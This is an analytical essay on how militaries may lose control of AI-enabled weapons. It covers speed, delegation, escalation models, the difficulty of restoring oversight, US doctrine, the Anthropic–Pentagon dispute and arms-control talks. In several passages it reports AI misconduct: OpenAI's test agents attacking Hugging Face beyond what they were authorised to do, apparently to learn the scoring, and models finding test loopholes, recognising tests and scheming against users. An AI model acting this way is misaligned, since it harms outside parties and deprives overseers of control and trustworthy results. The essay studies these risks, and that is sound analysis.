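For war at machine speed, Chin and colleagues' definition is the most useful, because it covers Scharre's fear that leaders could start a war but be unable to limit or end it. It is also very broad. They give the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940, as an example of how control fails, although most people would call the result a defeat. To narrow the definition, one could count only goals that leaders would probably have achieved without delegating.

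### Four cases

The table sorts cases by whether someone deliberately gave a system the authority it used, and whether the system behaved as its operators intended.

| | The system behaved as intended | The system behaved in unintended ways |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone deliberately gave it authority** | Flash crash, May 2010: an investor's program sold at the rate he had set, regardless of price, and helped to push the market down. | Patriot, April 2003: a battery in automatic mode fired at a missile that did not exist and killed an American pilot. |
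| **Nobody deliberately gave it authority** | Minab, February 2026: staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence, a task it apparently did not have. | Hugging Face, July 2026: OpenAI's agents left a test and attacked another company. |

The flash crash is an example from finance because no war is yet known to have escalated between automated forces that followed their rules. It was also a mild loss of control, since the exchange could halt all the traders at once.

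The Patriot case shows that people can give away authority without realising it, as the officer who ordered the launchers made ready did. In a March 2026 essay for CNAS, Scharre says people were "in the loop" in both of the fatal Patriot incidents of 2003. He considers the resulting loss of trust even more damaging than the shootdowns, because the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. The military regained control by not using the weapon, which would be a poor option for a force under heavy missile attack.

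At Minab, staff used Maven in a role that nobody seems to have assigned to it, and the software may have worked as designed. Approval can become routine in this way without anyone deciding to delegate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

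In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The test called for hacking, but nobody had authorised an attack on an outside company.

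According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July the company found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. Since OpenAI could regain control, the incident does not meet the 2026 Safety Report's definition of loss of control. It fits better with the European Union's code of practice, which, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI took a week after the attack to identify the source, even though no enemy was pressing it to decide within seconds.

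### When the machines obey

The case for calling the loss of control a choice assumes that the machines obey orders. Suppose a president decides during a naval battle to seek a ceasefire. The fleet's machines would obey at once, but the order takes ten minutes to reach them and the battle is over after four. The president cannot change the aim of the fighting in time, and better alignment would make no difference. Chin and colleagues count too little reaction time among the ways to lose control. If the president approved the fleet's rules knowing how short a battle might be, the president accepted this possible loss of control in advance.

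Human decisions can also turn a small technical failure into a large loss of control. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI system for monitoring a border starts making too many errors. The government feels that it has lost control of the border and decides to send troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring state sees this as aggression, and the two move toward a war that neither wanted.

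American policy now appears to make the trade explicitly. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Most of the memorandum is about fielding AI quickly. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells officials to treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive and to measure "deployment velocity". He wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and feedback from the field within days. In the same passage he asks for measurements of "operational cycle-time" without defining it. The term could mean how quickly a project revises its software, or how quickly a unit goes from detecting a target to striking it.

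The part of Hegseth's memorandum most clearly about decision speed is the Agent Network project, whose scope extends to "kill chain execution". But Hegseth neither tells commanders to let machines fire without human approval nor requires that approval. The memorandum is therefore strong evidence of a race to field AI, but much weaker evidence of a decision to remove people from the approval of strikes. Fielding AI quickly could still lead to their removal.

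Hegseth does not define "alignment" either. Specialists in AI safety would take it to mean that a model does what its operators intend, in which case he would be accepting some misbehaviour by AI in exchange for speed. In a government memorandum, the word could also mean agreement between offices or consistency with policy, as "aligned" and "aligns" do elsewhere in the document. The safety meaning is more natural in a passage about the risks of AI, but Hegseth could have meant either.

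If Hegseth did mean it in that sense, the sentence combines the two explanations. A government that knowingly fields a system with imperfect alignment has chosen to risk an alignment failure. It is doubtful that taking this risk gains much speed. In his CNAS essay, Scharre supports the strategy's focus on speed, but he calls it a fallacy that policies or ethical worries hold back military AI. He blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. If he is right, the Pentagon could field AI much faster without accepting less reliable systems.

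### Why the choice may not be free

Aristotle discussed a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. The captain acts voluntarily, but nobody would choose to lose the cargo in ordinary circumstances. A government that delegates because it expects its rival to do so is in a similar position. In the delegation game, it can prefer both sides to keep oversight and still do better by giving up its own. Unlike the captain, governments create the danger for each other and could remove it together.

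No single government chooses the joint result. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that people usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, which directs attention to the last step before the harm. They add a third category, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances. In the case of the two swarms that clashed after a glint of sunlight, investigators looking for an accident would examine the sensor, and those looking for misuse would examine the commander who switched the swarm on. Investigators looking for structural causes would ask why two governments had placed swarms so close together with orders to fire within a split second.

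In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, the last being those that no single actor intended. They put autonomous weapons under misuse and say that races make every risk worse. A war between two obedient swarms would fit several of these categories, and Grey and Segerie acknowledge that most real risks combine causes.

Structural explanations can understate leaders' responsibility. A government under pressure still has options, and nuclear-armed rivals have publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons. The pressure explains why leaders see restraint as a disadvantage, but they remain responsible for how they weigh that disadvantage.

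People can also lose control gradually, without making any decision they would recognise as giving it up. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises their argument that even incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over society, without any AI system seeking power. Chin and colleagues add that, in this account, economies, cultures and states could each drift away from what people want because of their incentives.

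If a military each year delegated to AI a tenth of the decisions that people still made, people would make 35 percent of the original decisions after ten years and 12 percent after twenty. Officials might have examined each yearly step carefully, but nobody would have considered a proposal to delegate 88 percent. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast about whole societies, so it does not show that armed forces are on this path, but it fits the gradual handover that Scharre expects.

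Leaders also need to know what they are accepting, and they may misjudge how reliable a system is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, and some find loopholes that earn a good score without doing the task. A model could therefore do better in testing than in service. Updates can also change its performance. Chin and colleagues cite an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, who complained in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude produced worse results after an update while making 80 times as many requests. Hegseth's 30-day target would leave little time to discover such changes after a model's release.

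Companies have made similar mistakes when they replaced people with AI. Klarna, a financial technology company, reported in 2024 that AI assistants handled two-thirds of its customer service chats. It reduced its workforce, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could learn this from ordinary business, but an army might not discover that it had trusted its software too much until the first hours of a war.

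### How speed and misalignment multiply

The 2026 Safety Report lists three conditions for active loss of control. An AI system must be able to undermine control, tend to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. The danger of a deployment depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is permitted to do. A military that lets AI decide whether to fire is deliberately providing much of that opportunity.

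Speed then reduces the time in which people could correct a mistake. A rough estimate of the harm is

unintended attacks = share of decisions that go wrong × decisions a minute × minutes until people intervene

If people need five minutes to notice a problem and stop the system, the expected numbers are:

| Share of decisions that go wrong | 10 decisions a minute | 600 decisions a minute |
|---|---|---|
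| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 3 |

If a military made its software ten times more reliable but then let it decide sixty times as fast, the expected number of unintended attacks would rise from 0.5 to 3. Its forces would be more dangerous even though its tests showed a great improvement in reliability. These figures are illustrative and assume that errors occur at a steady rate. A fault that affected every decision at once would do far more harm.

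The time until people intervene may also depend on the system. In the CNAS essay, Scharre warns that an AI could selectively give analysts information that confirms what they already believe about the enemy. He also describes scheming, in which a system secretly works against its users, as a new kind of insider threat. His evidence is deceptive behaviour in tests, which does not show that a military system has behaved this way. But a system that hid its errors would increase both the first and last terms in the formula.

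Perfect alignment would eliminate unintended attacks, but it would not stop two forces that follow orders from escalating. Speed is dangerous both because it magnifies errors and because it can leave leaders unable to redirect the machines even when they make no errors.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued openly about part of this trade. According to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic was one of four companies that received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Hegseth's January memorandum called for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

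Anthropic asked for two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that the most advanced current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

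The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a supplier whose product might refuse to work. It told the court that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government gave evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. A defender of the Pentagon could add that elected leaders, rather than a company, should decide which lawful weapons the country uses.

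The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it requested.

The courts have also disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's two designations was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding the Pentagon's concern reasonable even without malicious intent by the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim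 that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The appeals court's ruling concerns the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier and does not establish that Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

Both Anthropic and the Pentagon fear a system that has authority and does not behave as they want, but Anthropic worries that it would attack the wrong people and the Pentagon that it would refuse to act. A refusal can be what the developer intended and still be a failure for the commander. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for this by defining misalignment relative to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a claim that a military AI is aligned needs to specify with whom.

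The bargaining supports the view that people are choosing the trade, because both sides knew what they were arguing about. But one company may have little control over the outcome. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. If other suppliers accept "any lawful use", Anthropic's refusal changes who provides the models but not whether autonomous weapons use them.

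Anthropic's stated objection was that today's models are not reliable enough, so better models could remove it. A fully reliable weapon that never refused a lawful order would meet the concerns both sides raised about autonomous weapons. Rival forces with such weapons could still escalate faster than their governments could respond.

### What each diagnosis implies for remedies

If misalignment is the cause, engineers can test and monitor for it, and commanders can limit what a system can reach and do. Better containment might have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, and better classification would have prevented the Patriot launch. These measures do little to prevent loss of control when states choose to delegate decisions to systems that follow orders. In the delegation game, greater reliability can even make states delegate sooner.

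If leaders are choosing to trade oversight for speed, the remedy is to change that choice. They can refuse to delegate certain decisions, keep forces far enough apart to allow time for orders, or limit how much a machine may do before a person renews its authority. In the flash crash, a more reliable selling program would have sold just as many contracts, but a five-second trading halt helped stop the fall. If rivalry drives the choice, a state that limits only its own machines may put itself at a disadvantage, so the remedy also has to change what that state expects from its rival.

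Militaries need better records when delegation is gradual and unnoticed. A military could list which checks people perform and which they leave to software, and count how often reviewers change a recommendation. At Minab, such a list might have shown that nobody was responsible for finding outdated entries.

Because a system's speed multiplies the harm from its misalignment, a government that accepts imperfect alignment should limit both together. Suppose it will accept an expected 0.1 unintended attacks before people can intervene, its system launches an unintended attack once in 1,000 decisions, and its staff need five minutes to stop the system. The system may then make at most 20 decisions a minute. If the staff can stop it in half the time, the limit rises to 40.

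## Whether oversight can be restored once it is given up

A commander who has let a machine fire by itself can usually switch it back to manual within seconds. Rebuilding the staff who used to make the decisions may take years, and a government may not dare to start while a rival's machines stay automatic. A force that can switch its weapons back to manual may therefore still be unable to restore human oversight.

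### From a switch to a staff

On an Aegis ship, an officer can stop every launch by turning one key. This restores human control only if the crew can do the work the machine was doing. A captain like Galluch, who was willing to sail without active doctrine, presumably has such a crew. Sailors who had only ever watched the automatic mode would have less idea what to do after turning the key. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

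A headquarters can lose its skills in the same way. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for two hours each takes 168 people working twelve-hour shifts. Suppose a force has kept only 20 reviewers, can train 40 a year, and loses a tenth of its reviewers to other jobs each year. It would need five years to get back to 168. Training may be slower in the first years, because the 20 who remain would have to teach the newcomers while reviewing targets themselves.

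The Pentagon already struggles to staff the oversight that its own guidelines call for. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The division that teaches the guidelines was allowed in 2023 to hire ten people. By February it had hired three, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the other posts. The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects, a small sample. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. A military that doesn't monitor the systems it uses will find it hard to tell when it should take a decision back from AI.

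New organisations can also make oversight harder to restore. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, under a four-star officer and with new career fields for robotics. Its mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces, which remote pilots can operate, so creating the command does not in itself delegate decisions to AI. But if it later does delegate them, thousands of people will have built careers that depend on that delegation.

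Dependence on suppliers also makes oversight harder to restore. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, calls AI a technology that the United States "cannot easily walk away from".

### The price of going back

The delegation game can show how such costs trap a state. In that game, c is the harm a state expects from accidents with its own machines, and l is what it loses by being slower than an automated rival. Facing such a rival, a state delegates if c is less than l. To return to oversight it must also pay r, the cost of rebuilding staff, training and equipment, so it goes back only if

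c > l + r

With l = 5 and r = 2, a state delegates if c is below 5 but returns only if c is above 7. A state with c = 6 would therefore refuse to delegate today, but would not go back if it had already delegated. It could have delegated by mistake, for instance by expecting the harm from accidents to be 4 and learning in its first serious crisis that it was 6.

The inequality treats r as if it recurred as often as the other losses. Suppose instead that c and l are yearly losses and r occurs only once. A state with c = 6 then loses 1 less each year by restoring oversight, which makes up for r in two years. A government that expects a long rivalry should accept that one-time loss, but one that fears a war next spring will not, since its forces would be weakest halfway through the change.

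The trap also depends on the rival staying automated whatever the first state does. If the first state restores oversight and the rival stays automated, the rival gains g from being faster but loses c to its own accidents, for a net of g − c. If it follows the first state, it loses only r. With g = 3, it does better by following when c is above 5. The table assumes that both states face the same losses.

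| Harm from accidents (c) | Would a state delegate now, facing an automated rival? | Would it go back if the rival stayed automated? | Would the rival follow if it went back first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes |

When c is 6, each state loses 6 if neither restores oversight and only 2 if both do. A state that restores it first loses 2 if the rival follows and 7 if the rival does not, so it should go first if it thinks the rival is more than 20 percent likely to follow. When c is 4, both states would still gain by restoring oversight together, but each would gain more if only the other did, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

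So r may not be the main obstacle to restoring oversight. A state acting alone benefits from restoring it only if c exceeds 7, and 5 of that 7 comes from the fear of being slower. If two states can bind each other, they benefit once c exceeds 2.

### What made earlier reversals possible

States and regulators have taken back authority before, under conditions that differ in useful ways.

In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised a few senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or had killed him. Declassified records show that he worried someone down the chain of command might do something foolish. John F. Kennedy left the arrangement in place but ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson narrowed the instructions so that commanders could no longer answer a conventional attack with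 nuclear weapons on their own authority.

Johnson could narrow the instructions without needing anything from Moscow. By then the United States had missile submarines at sea and a command post permanently in the air, so a surprise attack was less likely to leave nobody able to retaliate, which means that l in the game had fallen. Oversight was also easy to restore, because Eisenhower had delegated to officers, and a president could take the authority back by rewriting their orders. However, the Navy's weapons went without the coded locks for decades, so physical control lagged behind the written rules. And since the instructions were secret, narrowing them did nothing to reassure the Soviet Union.

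American bombers came off alert in two steps. During the 1960s, some were always in the air with nuclear weapons on board. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the Air Force ended the flights. Crews kept waiting beside loaded bombers on the ground, ready to take off within about fifteen minutes, until President George H. W. Bush ordered them to stand down on 27 September 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching measures eight days later.

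Bush took his bombers off alert first and Gorbachev followed, as in the row of the table where c is 6. Bush could take that risk because land-based missiles and submarines stayed on alert and the Soviet Union was collapsing. Satellites could show whether bombers stood ready at the end of a runway. By most accounts, the Soviet air force had not kept its bombers at comparable readiness, so Gorbachev gave up less than Bush did. Either country could also have reloaded its bombers within days, so the step carried little risk and was easy to undo.

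After the fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the military first stopped relying on the system, then tried to change how people used it. The Defense Science Board recommended in 2005 that operators get more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which meant new software and displays as well as different training. Taking Patriot out of use had been easy because Iraq's air force never flew and its missile attacks were few. Producing crews who could disagree with the computer's output was slower. Hawley warned about poorly trained crews in 2017, fourteen years after the accidents.

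Financial markets, by contrast, added trading halts after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23 percent, partly because programs sold futures automatically as prices dropped. A presidential commission recommended the halts, and the exchanges introduced them in 1988. They did not trigger in the flash crash of 2010 because the fall was about 9 percent, just short of the 10 percent threshold. Regulators then lowered the threshold to 7 percent and added halts for single stocks. In March 2020, the new rule stopped trading across the whole market on four days.

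The trading halts bound everyone, so no trader lost speed relative to another, and an authority could punish anyone who ignored them. The exchanges kept the fast programs rather than returning to manual trading, but limited how far prices could move before people had time to think. For armed forces, keeping automation and limiting what it can do before people have time to think is probably a more realistic aim than removing it.

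No state in these cases returned decisions to humans while fighting an enemy that stayed faster. Johnson and Bush had secure forces in reserve, the Patriot crews had almost no targets, and the traders had a common regulator. The precedents support the claim that people can take authority back when l is low, but they offer little guidance for a war between equals.

### Authority with limits

A government can make later reversal easier by writing limits into the delegation from the start, for example by having the authority expire. A swarm might have permission to fire for 30 seconds, after which it must stop unless an officer renews the permission. This limit works even if nobody notices an error. If the swarm makes 600 decisions a minute and one in 1,000 results in an unintended attack, it will launch 0.3 unintended attacks on average before the permission expires, compared with 3 if it keeps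 firing until people notice and stop it after five minutes.

An enemy who knows that a swarm's permission expires may jam the renewal signal and attack when the swarm stops firing. Commanders will therefore want longer permissions. An officer who has to renew one every 30 seconds may also soon do it without checking whether it is justified. An expiry date restores oversight only if somebody has the time and authority to refuse renewal.

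Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 uses temporary permission for the opposite purpose. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it directs officials to grant interim or time-limited approvals so that troops can use equipment before the paperwork is complete. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum covers approval to field equipment and does not change the rules for using it. Still, it makes refusing more work than agreeing, and the same incentive would make any permission that depends on renewal a weaker check.

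Limits on place and target restrict what a machine can do even if nobody is watching. A navy could confine its swarm to a patch of open sea and let it shoot only at incoming drones and missiles, never at the ships that launched them. In the escalation model, this keeps k, the factor by which each exchange multiplies the fighting, close to zero. It is perhaps the easiest safeguard to adopt, and close-in guns already work this way. However, the machine still has to recognise the target, and the Patriot system misidentified the British Tornado. An enemy can also place its launchers just outside the permitted area and fire without the swarm shooting back.

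Automatic pauses limit the number of replies. If k is 1.02 and a swarm must stop after 60 exchanges, the fighting can grow only 3.3-fold, however long people take to react. But a known stopping point can also prompt people to act before it is reached. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. Investors rushed to sell before the next halt, the market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators dropped the rule. A commander who expects his weapons to pause at a fixed point may likewise fire more of them beforehand. A pause on only one side also invites attack, so a state would probably want to exempt its close-in defences.

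### Forces that can wait, and governments that can talk

The most direct way to make human decisions viable is to lower l. Forces that can survive a first strike lower it, as secure second-strike forces do for nuclear powers. An army can disperse its drones, hide them, add decoys and keep some out of range. If such measures cut l from 5 to 3, the threshold for going back drops from 7 to 5, and the trapped state with c = 6 can restore oversight without its rival's help.

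This remedy needs no trust or inspection, but it costs money every year, and some valuable things cannot be hidden. An aircraft carrier or a port will remain a target that somebody has to defend within seconds. Better surveillance by the rival would raise l again.

Hotlines help after the first clash. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In the example of the two swarms, the northern government could call to say that its drones had not fired. The call would come too late to save the swarms, which were gone after two and a half minutes, but it might prevent the second battle.

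The southern government would have to believe the call, however, and a state that had planned the attack would say the same thing. The southern government might also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to call him in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A line between governments is most useful when the machines on both sides have already paused, because talking can then still prevent losses.

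Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would begin earlier, in peacetime. He models it on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which required American and Soviet captains to keep a safe distance and refrain from simulated attacks on each other's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. A similar forum for autonomous systems could let two militaries explain a drone's strange behaviour before it causes a crisis. They might also agree on simple rules, such as how close a patrol drone may come to a warship.

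Captains in 1972 could see the other ship and describe what it had done. When software steers a drone, neither side may know why it swerved, and its owner has a reason to hide a fault that an enemy could exploit. Militaries also can't report incidents they fail to notice. OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it had no military reason to keep quiet.

### Checking a rival's software

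A state that returns to oversight and wants its rival to do the same needs a way to check whether the rival has. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth accept that software makes this difficult. They suggest intrusive inspections and limits on physical features, observable behaviour and computing hardware.

Physical features are the easiest to check. Inspectors could confirm that a launcher needs a person to close a circuit by hand, or that a drone carries no processor able to recognise targets. Reversing such features would take a state longer than changing a software setting, though a determined state could refit its launchers in secret. Observers at exercises could see whether crews wait for an order before firing, but crews may behave differently in a war. Limits on large computing centres might slow the training of new models but would do little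 about a small program already running on a drone.

Even a weak check could matter if a state's choice is finely balanced. Suppose a state with c = 6 has a rival that claims to have restored oversight. If the claim is true, the state loses 2 by restoring oversight too and 3 by staying automated. If the claim is false, it loses 7 by restoring oversight and 6 by staying automated. It should therefore restore oversight only if it thinks the chance that the rival is still automated is below 50 percent. Suppose it starts at 60 percent, and an inspection would expose an automated rival four times in ten. If the inspectors find nothing, the estimate falls to 47 percent, which is just low enough for the state to restore oversight. If the inspection would expose such a rival only one time in ten, the estimate falls only to 57 percent, and the state stays automated. Because software is so easy to alter,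 critics can reasonably argue that most inspections would be closer to the one-in-ten case. No pair of rivals has tried inspections for autonomous weapons, so these detection rates are guesses.

### Directive 3000.09 and American doctrine

The United States has the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons, and they are changing. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, some weapons must pass a review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This works against gradual delegation, because someone must review the larger change and sign off on it.

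The rule depends on how officials judge the size of a change. Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their release. If a weapon used such a model, officials would have to hold a senior review for almost every update or decide that each one was too small to need it. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Tan argues that the wording should be sharper because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

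On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. As of early December, there was still no public confirmation that the Pentagon had met the 3 September deadline. The order, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and can "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify how quickly people must be able to act, so a swarm that its owners could correct only after the battle might satisfy the definition.

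The memorandum also asserts that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It offers no evidence for this, but in the delegation game the belief matters whether or not it is true.

The armed forces' targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it, makes a similar argument from speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes its statement that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI does so while people monitor. The passage is in a chapter about the future and does not authorise anything yet. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.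 A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Some members of Congress want to slow the revision of the directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the Pentagon would offset the risks of a rapid update. Quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credits the 2023 text with ensuring that weapons operate within geographical limits and that people can terminate their use. He also warns of a danger that the game leaves out, which is that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded American weapon into hitting an ally, in the hope that the ally would then close its bases to American forces.

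The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that would put a framework stressing human judgment into law, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder to reverse than a directive, which the defence secretary can rewrite. For now, Congress is mainly entitled to information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and give the reasons. Until 2029, the committees must also receive a yearly report on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

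### The talks in Geneva

Since a state that restores oversight on its own may lose the most, international rules could in principle do what trading halts did for the markets. The main negotiations on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the parties agreed that a group of government experts should develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

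The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and many governments had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed because the convention works by consensus and one objection can block it. Diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that Russia also raised procedural objections that led to some sessions being cancelled.

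The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a case. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that after more than ten years of discussion, the parties have for the first time agreed to draft something, and that the experts had already found consensus on possible elements. The laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. But those laws govern whom a weapon may hit, so two swarms could destroy each other over open water and escalate a war without breaking them.

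Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single state could block a text. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states moved to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure, since its members would be bound by limits that didn't apply to those powers.

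Some of the states that resist a treaty have made voluntary commitments. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. One of its commitments is to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and provides for no inspections. Enthusiasm for such texts has since faded. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that by February 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel had all declined to sign another joint declaration. It also quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

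### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing are building a smaller arrangement. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The agreement includes a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry called the talks an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

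Progress since then is hard to judge. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the two countries had established the dialogue and were still setting up the warning channel. He also expected them to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Neither government had published results from a formal round by early December.

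Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle them. He thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

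Most of the examples under discussion involve runaway agents, cyberattacks, or criminals and terrorists who get hold of dangerous capabilities. Bessent's list of possible topics in September did not mention drone swarms or automatic air defences. The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 covers only nuclear weapons, so neither arrangement would cover conventional weapons unless the two governments add them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow.
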